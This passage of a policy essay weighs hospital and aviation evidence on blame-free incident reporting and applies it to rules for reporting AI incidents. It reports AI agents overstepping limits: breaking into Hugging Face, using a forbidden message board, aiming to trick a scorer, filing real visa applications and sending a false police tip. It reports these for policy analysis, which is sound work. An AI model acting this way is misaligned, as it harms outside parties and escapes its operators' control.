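| Care became safer and staff became much more candid | 800 | 25% | 200 |

A manager who sees only the reports cannot tell whether a change in their number reflects a change in injuries or in how often staff report them. The usual remedy is to have trained reviewers read a sample of patients' records, look for injuries, and check how many of those injuries staff had reported. This is slow and expensive, so most studies don't do it.

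Where researchers have checked, the share of incidents that get reported is usually low. *Patient safety in primary care* cites a study by Classen and colleagues in which voluntary reporting missed 90% of adverse events (injuries caused by treatment). When so few events are reported, a modest change in people's willingness to report can easily hide a real change in safety.

### Edmondson's study of drug errors

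Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how organisations learn, ran into this problem when she tested her expectation that well-led hospital units would make fewer drug errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately rated their unit and its nurse manager.

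The units with better ratings had more detected errors. Detection rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and their correlation with the quality of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

Edmondson concluded that staff under better managers were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

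According to a note in the paper, the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because staff had reported them. For errors that also showed up in the charts, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. This is roughly what we would expect if a good manager affects how candid staff are more than how many mistakes they make.

Edmondson's study covered only eight units, and she warns that her data cannot separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. The study still suggests that fear of managers matters more than fear of lawsuits. The units' managers differed a great deal, but the units belonged to just two hospitals, so differences in the risk of being sued are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in detected errors.

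### What staff say stops them reporting

Surveys also suggest that managers deter reporting, though less clearly. Bahadori, Ravangard and colleagues (2013), in *The Factors Affecting the Refusal of Reporting on Medication Errors*, asked all 100 nurses on the wards of an Iranian hospital why they did not report drug errors, and managerial factors ranked first. In a survey of nurses in Jeddah, *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, between 50% and 60% agreed with each of a long list of reasons for not reporting, including blame, the manager's reaction, punishment, the courts, malpractice suits and looking incompetent in front of colleagues.

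When people agree with nearly every reason on a list, the survey cannot show which one matters most. People also find it easier to tell a researcher that they fear punishment than that they could not be bothered to fill in the form.

Some of the reasons staff don't report have little to do with fear. Boothman, Imhoff and Campbell, in *Nurturing a Culture of Patient Safety and Achieving Lower Malpractice Risk*, mention staff who don't know what to report or have seen earlier reports lead to no change. According to *Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation* (2018), an American programme that gave outpatient clinics education and feedback raised reports from 1.3 to 12.0 per 10,000 patient encounters, but the rate fell to 3.2 after the programme ended.

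*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Staff with supportive employers were generally less distressed, but none of the studies followed incident reporting over time to see whether it changed with the employer's response. It is plausible that staff report more incidents to kinder employers, and Edmondson's results support this, but recent research has barely tested it.

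### Prosecutors and licensing boards

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a patient a muscle-paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught reported the error promptly. The hospital dismissed her eight days later, the state took away her licence, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of abusing or neglecting an impaired adult.

Many nurses' organisations predicted that other nurses would stop reporting errors. A few months after the verdict, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney interviewed eight nurses at one American hospital for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024). All of them thought the publicity might affect reporting. One asked, "Are you then going to report anything?" Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses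 had kept quiet.

These interviews show that the case frightened some nurses, but not that reporting fell, because the researchers did not count reports and the nurses had volunteered to talk about the subject. Paradiso (2022) writes in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses feared individual blame for system errors even before the verdict. The nurses also directed much of their anger at Vaught's hospital, which they thought had abandoned her, so the case combines fear of prosecution with fear of an employer. Kentucky responded in March 2024 with a law that protects health workers from prosecution for unintentional errors.

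In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors prosecuted three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, writing in *Flight International*, reports that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. The head of the Dutch air traffic service said the service was still suffering the effects.

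The figure is a raw count from organisations that were campaigning for legal protection. But a prosecution is unlikely to have halved the number of incidents, so most of the fall was probably due to people not reporting them. In Denmark, reporting rose after a 2001 law made it compulsory for aviation staff and protected those who reported. *Implementation of a mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for civil aviation* (2003), a Danish paper for the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, gives an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations.

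### Victims' lawyers

The evidence about lawsuits is weaker, and much of it counts against premise 4. If lawsuits were the main reason for silence, doctors should be more open where patients sue less. Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues (2006) surveyed more than 2,600 doctors for *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients*. Canadian patients sue less often than Americans, but Canadian and American doctors had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors. Doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. The researchers suggested that the culture of medicine might be a bigger obstacle than the law. However, the survey covered attitudes to telling patients, and doctors could behave differently in an internal review.

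Norway is a harder test because patients there, as elsewhere in Scandinavia, can get compensation without proving negligence. Norwegian law also requires staff to report serious incidents and protects them from sanctions when they do. Yet *Adverse events reporting by obstetric units in Norway* found that the units' own reporting systems contained fewer than 10% of the birth complications it examined. The units reported less than a fifth of even the very serious ones.

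Sweden's results are similar. *Patient safety in primary care* describes a study by Öhrn and colleagues of 113 claims involving death or serious injury. Hospitals had reported only 20% of these cases to the National Board of Health and Welfare. The board also supervised health care at the time, so fear of the regulator may explain some of the underreporting. Fear of a negligence suit is a much less likely explanation.

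Removing most of the threat of lawsuits does not produce anything close to full reporting. American reporting might still be higher if patients could not sue, but nobody has measured the same incidents in the same way under both systems.

### Denmark's protected reports

Denmark's Patient Safety Act, which took effect in 2004, addresses all these fears. *The Danish patient safety experience* (Lundgaard, Raboel et al., 2005) describes how it works. Hospital staff must report adverse events and near misses, but can do so anonymously. Their employer cannot discipline them for reporting, and the bodies that handle complaints, supervision and patient compensation cannot see the reports. The region that owns the hospital analyses each report, removes the names and sends it to the national health board.

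The protection covers only the report, so a patient can still complain about the event or apply for compensation, and a complaint can still lead to discipline as long as the evidence comes from somewhere else. Denmark therefore uses separate channels to investigate mistakes confidentially and to compensate patients for them.

Staff filed 5,740 reports in the first year, when the health board had expected about 3,000. Most gave their names, which suggests that they trusted the system. But a comparison with a forecast is weaker evidence of the law's effect than a comparison with a count from before the law would be. The law also made reporting compulsory in the same month that it protected staff who reported, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes. Copenhagen's hospitals had been collecting reports since 2002, and the number of reports there was already rising.

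By 2018 Denmark's total had grown to about 195,000 reports a year from hospitals, local authorities and other services, and 65% of the incidents had caused no harm (Graversen, 2019). The total grew partly because parliament and officials had widened the duty to report. The Copenhagen Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017) gives 42,797 hospital reports for 2016 and says the number had been falling since 2013.

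Most incidents still go unreported. *Learning and feedback from the Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* (Moeller et al., 2016) cites an estimate that staff report only 4% of them. The estimate comes from a busy emergency department, so it may be too low for other wards. The paper also cites a 2006 evaluation in which 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses said they did not report because they doubted that it would prevent future incidents. Another 10% of doctors and 16% of nurses thought the hospital handled reports badly. Legal protection probably helped, but some staff still doubted that reporting was worth the trouble.

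### Reporting at hospitals that disclose errors

The most direct test of premise 4 is what happens to reporting when a hospital starts admitting errors to patients. Lambert and colleagues found that incident reports nearly doubled and claims halved after the University of Illinois hospital introduced its communication-and-resolution program. The rise in reports continued for years. The university's *Quality and Risk Report* counts 3,244 reports of near misses and unsafe conditions in the first half of 2013, up from 3,128 a year earlier.

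Reports probably rose because staff reported a larger share of what went wrong. If openness with patients had discouraged staff from reporting, reports should have fallen. Care could instead have become twice as dangerous, but that would fit badly with the fall in claims.

The program may not explain all of the increase in reporting, though. The hospital let staff report anonymously, praised prompt reporters in a newsletter and charged departments more for malpractice insurance if they failed to report an injury. These measures would probably have raised reporting even if the hospital had told patients nothing. There was also no comparison hospital. Still, the Illinois case shows that a hospital can disclose errors, pay for them and persuade its staff to report more, which is enough to refute the strongest version of premise 4.

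For Michigan, Boothman and colleagues give survey scores instead of report counts. Staff's ratings of the hospital's safety culture rose steadily over six years, though Boothman and colleagues concede that cause and effect are hard to prove. Two of the paper's three authors were running the hospital's program or its medical staff at the time. At Mersey Care, reports rose, but the rise began before the trust changed its approach to discipline.

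Premise 4 therefore seems right about employers and prosecutors. It is much less convincing about victims' lawyers, the group a policy of openness is most likely to involve. A company can do more about the fear of being fired than about the fear of prosecution or lawsuits, because it decides whom to fire.

### From reports to changes

An organisation can collect thousands of reports without learning from them. According to *Adverse events management*, Copenhagen's public hospitals received 6,011 reports from 2002 to 2004 and completed 92 root cause analyses, which are detailed investigations of why an incident happened. That is about one for every 65 reports. Investigating every report in depth would be wasteful because many describe the same problem. But *Analysis of Patient Safety Incidents in Primary Care* found that 35.8% of the incidents in one electronic register led to no action, and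 only 3.3% led to detailed analysis and a specific improvement.

The changes vary in strength. Safety specialists generally regard a change as strong if it works even when people are tired or distracted, and as weak if it depends on people remembering to be careful. Copenhagen's hospitals made a fairly strong change after 56 reports and a root cause analysis about infusion pumps. They limited each department to one type of pump, so nurses no longer had to switch between different controls. The hospitals also introduced a checking procedure after 12 reports of surgery on the wrong patient or body part, though staff caught five of these errors before the first cut. This change is weaker because a hurried team can skip the check.

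Moeller and colleagues surveyed 185 staff responsible for patient safety in one Danish region. About 40% said their preventive measures often or always targeted personal factors, while only 4% said their measures targeted workplace design that often. The law had removed punishment from the reporting system, but many of the people running it still focused on individuals when choosing preventive measures. Only about 35% said they often or always checked whether a measure had worked.

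At the national level, Lundgaard and colleagues described six safety alerts and some newsletters that mostly summarised the numbers. They thought the system's greatest weakness was that it didn't require anyone to produce recommendations. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Optimisation of the Danish incident reporting system* (2016) recommended that staff report only what is important. To learn, an organisation may need fewer reports and more people to act on them.

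Hospitals with communication-and-resolution programs have also made safety changes. In its first two years, the Illinois program carried out more than 100 investigations and made nearly 200 improvements. *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology...* (Duff-Brown, 2017) lists changes at the Massachusetts hospitals: new labels for high-risk drugs, coloured socks for patients likely to fall, and radio tags that help surgeons find sponges left inside a patient. The tags are probably the strongest change, since they can detect a sponge that everyone has overlooked. But a list of improvements does not show how many injuries the changes prevented.

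### Whether patients became safer

*Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that safety had improved under the Danish law, despite the substantial resources the country had spent on the reporting system. This finding was based on published research and interviews, so the law may still have had a benefit that nobody had shown.

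The evidence on communication-and-resolution programs is similar. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* gives rapid clinical improvement as their declared goal. Yet Thomas Gallagher, who supports the programs, said in 2018 that their link with patient safety was "largely theoretical", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*. He estimated that more than 200 organisations were trying them. A 2025 paper, *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, still says only that the programs "may" improve clinicians' ability to learn.

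The effect on safety is less certain than the effect on claims, partly because claims are easier to count than injuries. A hospital has to record every claim because it may have to pay. It learns of most injuries through staff reports, and a successful program should increase those reports even as care gets safer.

Serious injuries are also too rare at a single hospital for a moderate improvement to stand out from chance. Suppose a program reduces a hospital's serious preventable injuries from 20 a year to 16. Chance alone would commonly move the yearly count by four or five. With *T* years of records before the program and *T* years after it, the expected difference between the two totals is 4*T*, and the random error in that difference is about √(36*T*), or 6√*T*. The difference is twice the error only when *T* reaches nine, so a researcher would need 18 years of records, and over that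 time the hospital would also change its drugs, equipment and staff.

Most of the studies in Mello and colleagues' 2020 review of research on American malpractice law found no link between liability risk and the quality of care, and Zabinski and Black found that safety gradually worsened after states capped damages. These findings don't fit Premise 4, which implies that patients should be safer where lawsuits are less of a threat, because staff would speak more freely and hospitals would learn more. This is only an indirect test, since a cap reduces what a hospital pays without making its reviews any more secret. But if lawsuits do suppress learning, the effect is either small or offset by the incentive to avoid being sued.

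### What claims and patients can teach

Lawsuits may also help organisations learn, because a claimant has no reason to keep quiet about an error. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor, surveyed more than 400 people who handle risk, claims and quality at hospitals for *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). She found that hospitals had become more open despite lawsuits and used claims to find errors their own reporting systems had missed. Her respondents were describing their own work, so they may have overstated how open it was.

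The Swedish figures support her point about missed errors. If hospitals had reported only 20% of those 113 serious cases, claims could have alerted the authorities to the other 80%. Patients who never make a claim also know things that staff do not report. *Patient safety in primary care* cites a survey by Zhu and colleagues of 2,582 hospital patients, 29% of whom described some negative effect of their care. Doctors classified 71% of those cases as adverse events, or about one in five of all the patients surveyed.

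Large collections of malpractice claims can reveal patterns that a single hospital would miss. Candello, a database run by the Boston malpractice insurer CRICO, holds about a third of American malpractice claims. CRICO's *New Candello Report Reveals Communication Failures Between Providers and Patients are Rising* (2025) says that communication failures contributed to 40% of cases from 2014 to 2024, up from roughly 30% from 2009 to 2013. Within those cases, failures between staff and patients became more common, while failures among staff became slightly rarer. An internal review that interviews only staff could easily miss a conversation that the patient found confusing or dismissive.

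Anaesthesia is the best-known success in learning from malpractice claims. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began to study insurers' files on closed claims. They found many patients who had died or suffered brain damage because nobody had noticed in time that they were short of oxygen. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath became standard. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a review by Pegalis and Bal, which reported that deaths from anaesthesia fell from one in 10,000 procedures to one in 200,000 after safety measures that drew on past litigation. The review reported no test of statistical significance, and better drugs and training must have contributed. But the files clearly helped anaesthetists identify a problem they could fix.

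Michigan's hospitals learned more about safety from malpractice claims once they stopped settling weak ones. Boothman and colleagues explain that when a hospital settles claims regardless of merit, its staff come to see malpractice costs as bad luck. After Michigan began paying mainly where its care had been poor, it could search the remaining claims for departments and procedures that repeatedly caused injuries.

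Claims are still a poor replacement for internal reports. They often arrive years after the injury, and patients make them for only a small fraction of negligent injuries. They also overrepresent severe harm and angry patients, which may be one reason communication failures appear in so many of them. A near miss almost never produces a claim, although it can reveal the same weakness as a fatal error. Hospitals need both sources because each covers cases the other misses.

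### Software and AI companies

There seems to be little or no comparable evidence from software and AI companies. They seldom publish how many incidents their engineers report, so outsiders cannot make even the imperfect before-and-after comparison that is possible for Illinois. Schwarcz and colleagues' interviews were about written reports, and engineers may have kept talking freely to each other. A company could test premise 4 by having independent reviewers search samples of its agents' execution traces from before and after a lawsuit, and check how many of the incidents they find had been reported by staff.

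The Hugging Face attack suggests what such a test might find. By OpenAI's own account, its staff noticed the agents' behaviour three times beforehand, and each time somebody told colleagues. Nobody put the warnings together, and protecting staff from lawyers would not have solved that problem.

OpenAI also learned things about the attack from METR's investigators and from Hugging Face, the victim, that its own staff had missed.

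## Protecting companies from regulators in return for reports

A government can reduce people's fear of regulators and prosecutors by limiting the penalty when someone reports an incident that the authorities might never have discovered. Denmark made this offer to aviation and hospital staff, but a government can also make it to companies.

The victim loses little if the authorities waive only a fine, because the fine would have gone to the state, but could lose a great deal if the company also becomes harder to sue. The important questions about each rule are therefore whether anyone has to tell the victim, whether the victim keeps the right to sue, and whether the victim can use the report in that lawsuit.

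### How American pilots trade reports for leniency

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting confidential reports the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the job in 1976. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which also accepts reports from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

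A pilot who reports a mistake gives their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot to clear up details. They then date-stamp the strip, return it and remove anything else from the report that could identify the pilot. The anonymous report can go into a public database, and NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs too high, and the FAA notices on radar. The agency can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets certain conditions:

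- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

The FAA also may not use the report itself to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached.

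The system has received more than two million reports. As with hospitals, the number of reports doesn't measure how often things go wrong or whether flying became safer, but it suggests that people in aviation trust NASA's promise. An FAA inspector can't forget a confession after reading it, but NASA can make the promise credibly because it has nothing to gain from breaking it.

NASA does not notify victims, and reports seldom involve any because the system excludes accidents. The waiver binds only the FAA, so an injured passenger can still sue, but NASA's anonymous copy of a report would be of little use in court. Judges have disagreed about whether to protect similar reports, which airlines collect from their own pilots, from disclosure. A judge in Florida gave them limited protection after a crash near Cali, Colombia, and a judge in Kentucky refused to protect them after a crash in Lexington.

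Under its voluntary disclosure program, the FAA forgoes the fine if an airline that discovers its own violation reports it before the agency finds out, stops it immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. Unlike in NASA's program, the report goes to the enforcer, because somebody with authority has to check the fix. The American proposals for AI are closer to the FAA's program than to NASA's, since they would mainly protect companies.

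### What Washington has demanded of AI developers

In September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The White House began to demand such disclosures in October, after Anthropic reported that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load.

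President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert federal officials.

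The demand for a remedy is good for victims, but it gives them nothing they can enforce, and it offers developers no protection in return for reporting. A task force that collects reports and threatens those who report late is more like the FAA in 1975, which both collected reports and enforced the rules, than like NASA, which collected reports but had no enforcement power.

Another of Anthropic's cases shows why reporting "immediately" may not be soon enough. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so if it had been required to report incidents on discovery, the police would have found out only a week or two sooner.

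### The October incident practices

The day after the task force met, three federal agencies issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hoefer describes the practices' central idea, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if a hacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

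The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. By that definition, OpenAI could have had a near miss to report in late May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet. A report at that time might have prompted another developer to check its own test systems, much as United's warning could have helped TWA.

Developers who follow the practices keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. This would help a victim who later sues by preserving evidence. But under the reporting channels Hoefer describes, the reports go to the three agencies, not to the victim. Voluntary guidance also cannot create a legal privilege for what a company writes so, as Hoefer recognises, a claimant or a prosecutor could use a candid report too.

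### Leniency for companies that report

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the task force met on November 12 and discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Its members also heard about progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

Accounts conflict on what the task force then recommended. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to that summary, agencies should give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies affected by AI-driven attacks if they report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, instead describes leniency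 for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks.

The difference is important for victims. On the first reading, protection would go to a company like Hugging Face, which was itself a victim but could still face a regulator's questions about its users' data, while on the second it would go to a company like OpenAI. The first reading fits better with Constantin's account of the meeting, where the talk of legal protection concerned critical infrastructure.

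A White House memo of 7 December similarly requires agencies to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the aim is to learn more about the threats companies face, and that agencies should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the flaws they report.

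Agencies can soften their own enforcement, but they generally cannot cancel a victim's negligence claim under state law. That usually takes an act of Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a narrow example. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat data, such as an attacker's internet address, but a customer can still sue over the weak security that let the attacker in. The protections last until 11 December unless Congress extends them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

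### What prosecutors will credit

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. The guidance creates no new legal duties. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may credit a reasonable program even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem in time to fix and report it "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively".

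Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the truth). This resembles a just-culture test for companies because it separates honest failures from conscious ones. Prosecutors will give no credit to an executive who arranges not to hear about the agents' behaviour, or to a company whose only safeguard is telling its agents to follow the law.

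The guidance should make companies somewhat less afraid to report, without affecting anyone's right to sue. It may still cost some victims money, because a federal court can order a convicted company to compensate the people it harmed, but not if prosecutors decline to bring charges. The company also takes a risk by reporting, because most American courts hold that showing a privileged document to prosecutors gives up the privilege against everyone else.

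### Why California's threshold did not cover the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53 is one of the few American laws that require AI developers to report incidents. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

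The law's definition explains why. An incident qualifies in any of four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
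- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack injured nobody, and even Delangue's request for computing power came to only a tenth of $1 billion. The fourth situation is the most arguable, because the agents used a message board they were not supposed to have and aimed to trick the scorer. But someone would have to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

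New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that these laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, which no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met. The shorter deadline does not help people harmed by incidents that companies don't have to report.

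These laws also do little to encourage voluntary reports from companies. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they raise serious safety concerns, but it does not offer developers leniency in return for reports. It also exempts companies' reports from public-records requests, which keeps the reports from journalists and from victims who have not sued. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file.

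SB 53's threshold is not a limit on liability. California could still sue OpenAI over the attack, relying on other laws.

### Europe and the laws on stolen data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, although it is unclear whether the Act required it to. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

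Other developers could equally learn from this that reporting voluntarily could get them into trouble or that their reports should be complete. A published promise of leniency for full reports, but not for partial ones, would make the second lesson clearer.

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell the victim. All 50 American states also have laws on stolen personal data, which require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of information, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The duty normally falls on the company that held the data, which after a break-in like July's would be Hugging Face. The law could therefore require the victim to notify its users without requiring the same of the developer whose agents caused the breach.

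Without such a duty, developers choose when and how to tell people. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to publicly acknowledge that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

| Rule or policy | Must anyone tell the victim? | Can the victim still sue? | Can the victim use the report in court? |
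|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | No | Yes | Rarely, because NASA removes the names |
| Task force's October demand | Not clearly; developers must remedy harm | Yes | No protection announced |
| October incident practices | No binding duty | Yes | No new protection |
| White House memo of December | No duty reported | Yes, unless Congress changes the law | Depends on what agencies propose |
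| Justice Department guidance | No new duty | Yes | No new protection |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, under other laws | Exempt from public-records requests, but not privileged |
| EU AI Act | No general duty | Yes, under other laws | Depends on national law |
| State laws on data breaches | Yes, if certain personal data is exposed | Yes | Usually |

People keep the right to sue in every case in the table, but that right may be of little use. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) warns that existing law may not make clear who is liable when an agent hacks someone.

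### How far immunity should go

The case for wider immunity is that developers are the first to know about most incidents, and sometimes the only ones. If a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will advise it to report as little as the law allows. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal published by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, therefore recommends safe harbours against legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". It also suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

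Liability that arises from reporting is different from liability for the incident, so a company could be completely protected from the first and still owe the victim full damages.

Waiving only the regulator's fine may not produce many reports, though. Suppose the victim has not noticed an incident. Let *L* be the cost of the victim's claim, *F* the fine for hiding the incident, and *q* the chance that someone discovers it anyway. A company that reports pays no fine but faces the claim, so it pays *L*. A company that hides the incident can expect to pay *q*(*F* + *L*). Reporting is cheaper only if

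*F* > *L*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

If the victim's claim is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine would have to exceed $30 million for reporting to be cheaper than staying silent. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which would make reporting cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above about 91%. Real companies also care about their reputations, and the hospital studies suggest that many people who learn of an error never claim. But a waiver can remove only the regulator's penalty, and the company may be more worried about the victim's claim.

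Reducing *L*, as supporters of immunity might propose, would encourage reporting at the victim's expense. A government can instead raise the fine for concealment, or make discovery more likely by requiring developers to keep logs and letting other people report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims among those who can report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

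A near miss has no victim, so *L* is zero and waiving the fine is enough to make reporting cheaper than not reporting. This is a good reason to copy aviation's rule that excludes accidents from protection. Under that rule, OpenAI could have been protected for reporting what its staff saw in May, but not for the break-in that followed.

The case against a broad safe harbour is strongest where other rules are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the government must test new models but cannot block their release. If the testers miss their deadline, the developer can release the model. The institute treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop that would give the other duties force. In October the administration also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce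 AI safety, as Eastland reports, so if regulators now become more lenient, enforcement will depend more on victims' lawsuits.

Aviation is also an imperfect model. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake is usually on the aircraft and has a strong personal reason not to repeat it, whereas an AI developer is seldom the one its agents harm. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but the institute counts only about five frontier laboratories, so competitors could probably guess which one had filed a report. Engineers also have no licence that a regulator could agree not to suspend. They worry mainly about their employer, which could still dismiss them even if the regulator were lenient towards the company.

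### GovAI's proposals for independent investigation

GovAI's brief recommends piloting safe harbours alongside mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. This reporting would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack. The brief also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

Investigators would then not need the developer's invitation. METR and Redwood had to accept limits on what they could examine, and GovAI notes that such voluntary inquiries left important questions unanswered. Even the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

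Two of the other recommendations would help victims directly. More reliable attribution of agents would let a company in Hugging Face's position find out sooner whose agents had attacked it. Rules on what data developers must preserve would keep evidence available for investigators and courts. GovAI also wants developers to plan repairs, and it wants someone to check that they carry them out. This check would give victims better evidence of change than a company's own announcement.

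Staff may be less candid with an independent investigator who will publish the findings. Aviation deals with this problem by having NASA receive confidential reports of mistakes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents, and the FAA enforce the rules. NIST could plausibly receive reports of AI near misses because it does not regulate developers. But it would be poorly suited to investigating accidents unless Congress gave it the power to demand records and enough specialists to understand them.

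GovAI's seven recommendations do not include a duty to tell the victim. A legislature could add one by requiring a developer whose agent entered someone else's system to tell the owner before the developer could benefit from a safe harbour. A developer that can describe an intrusion to the government can usually describe it to the owner too, but the law would need exceptions, for instance when the police ask for a short delay or the developer cannot yet tell whose system it was.

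## How far the hospital evidence applies to AI developers

Once a developer knows whose system its agent entered, it has to decide what to tell the owner, how to investigate and whom to pay. Hospitals have tried ways of doing all of this with patients, but AI developers and the outsiders their agents harm differ from hospitals and patients.

### Strangers instead of patients

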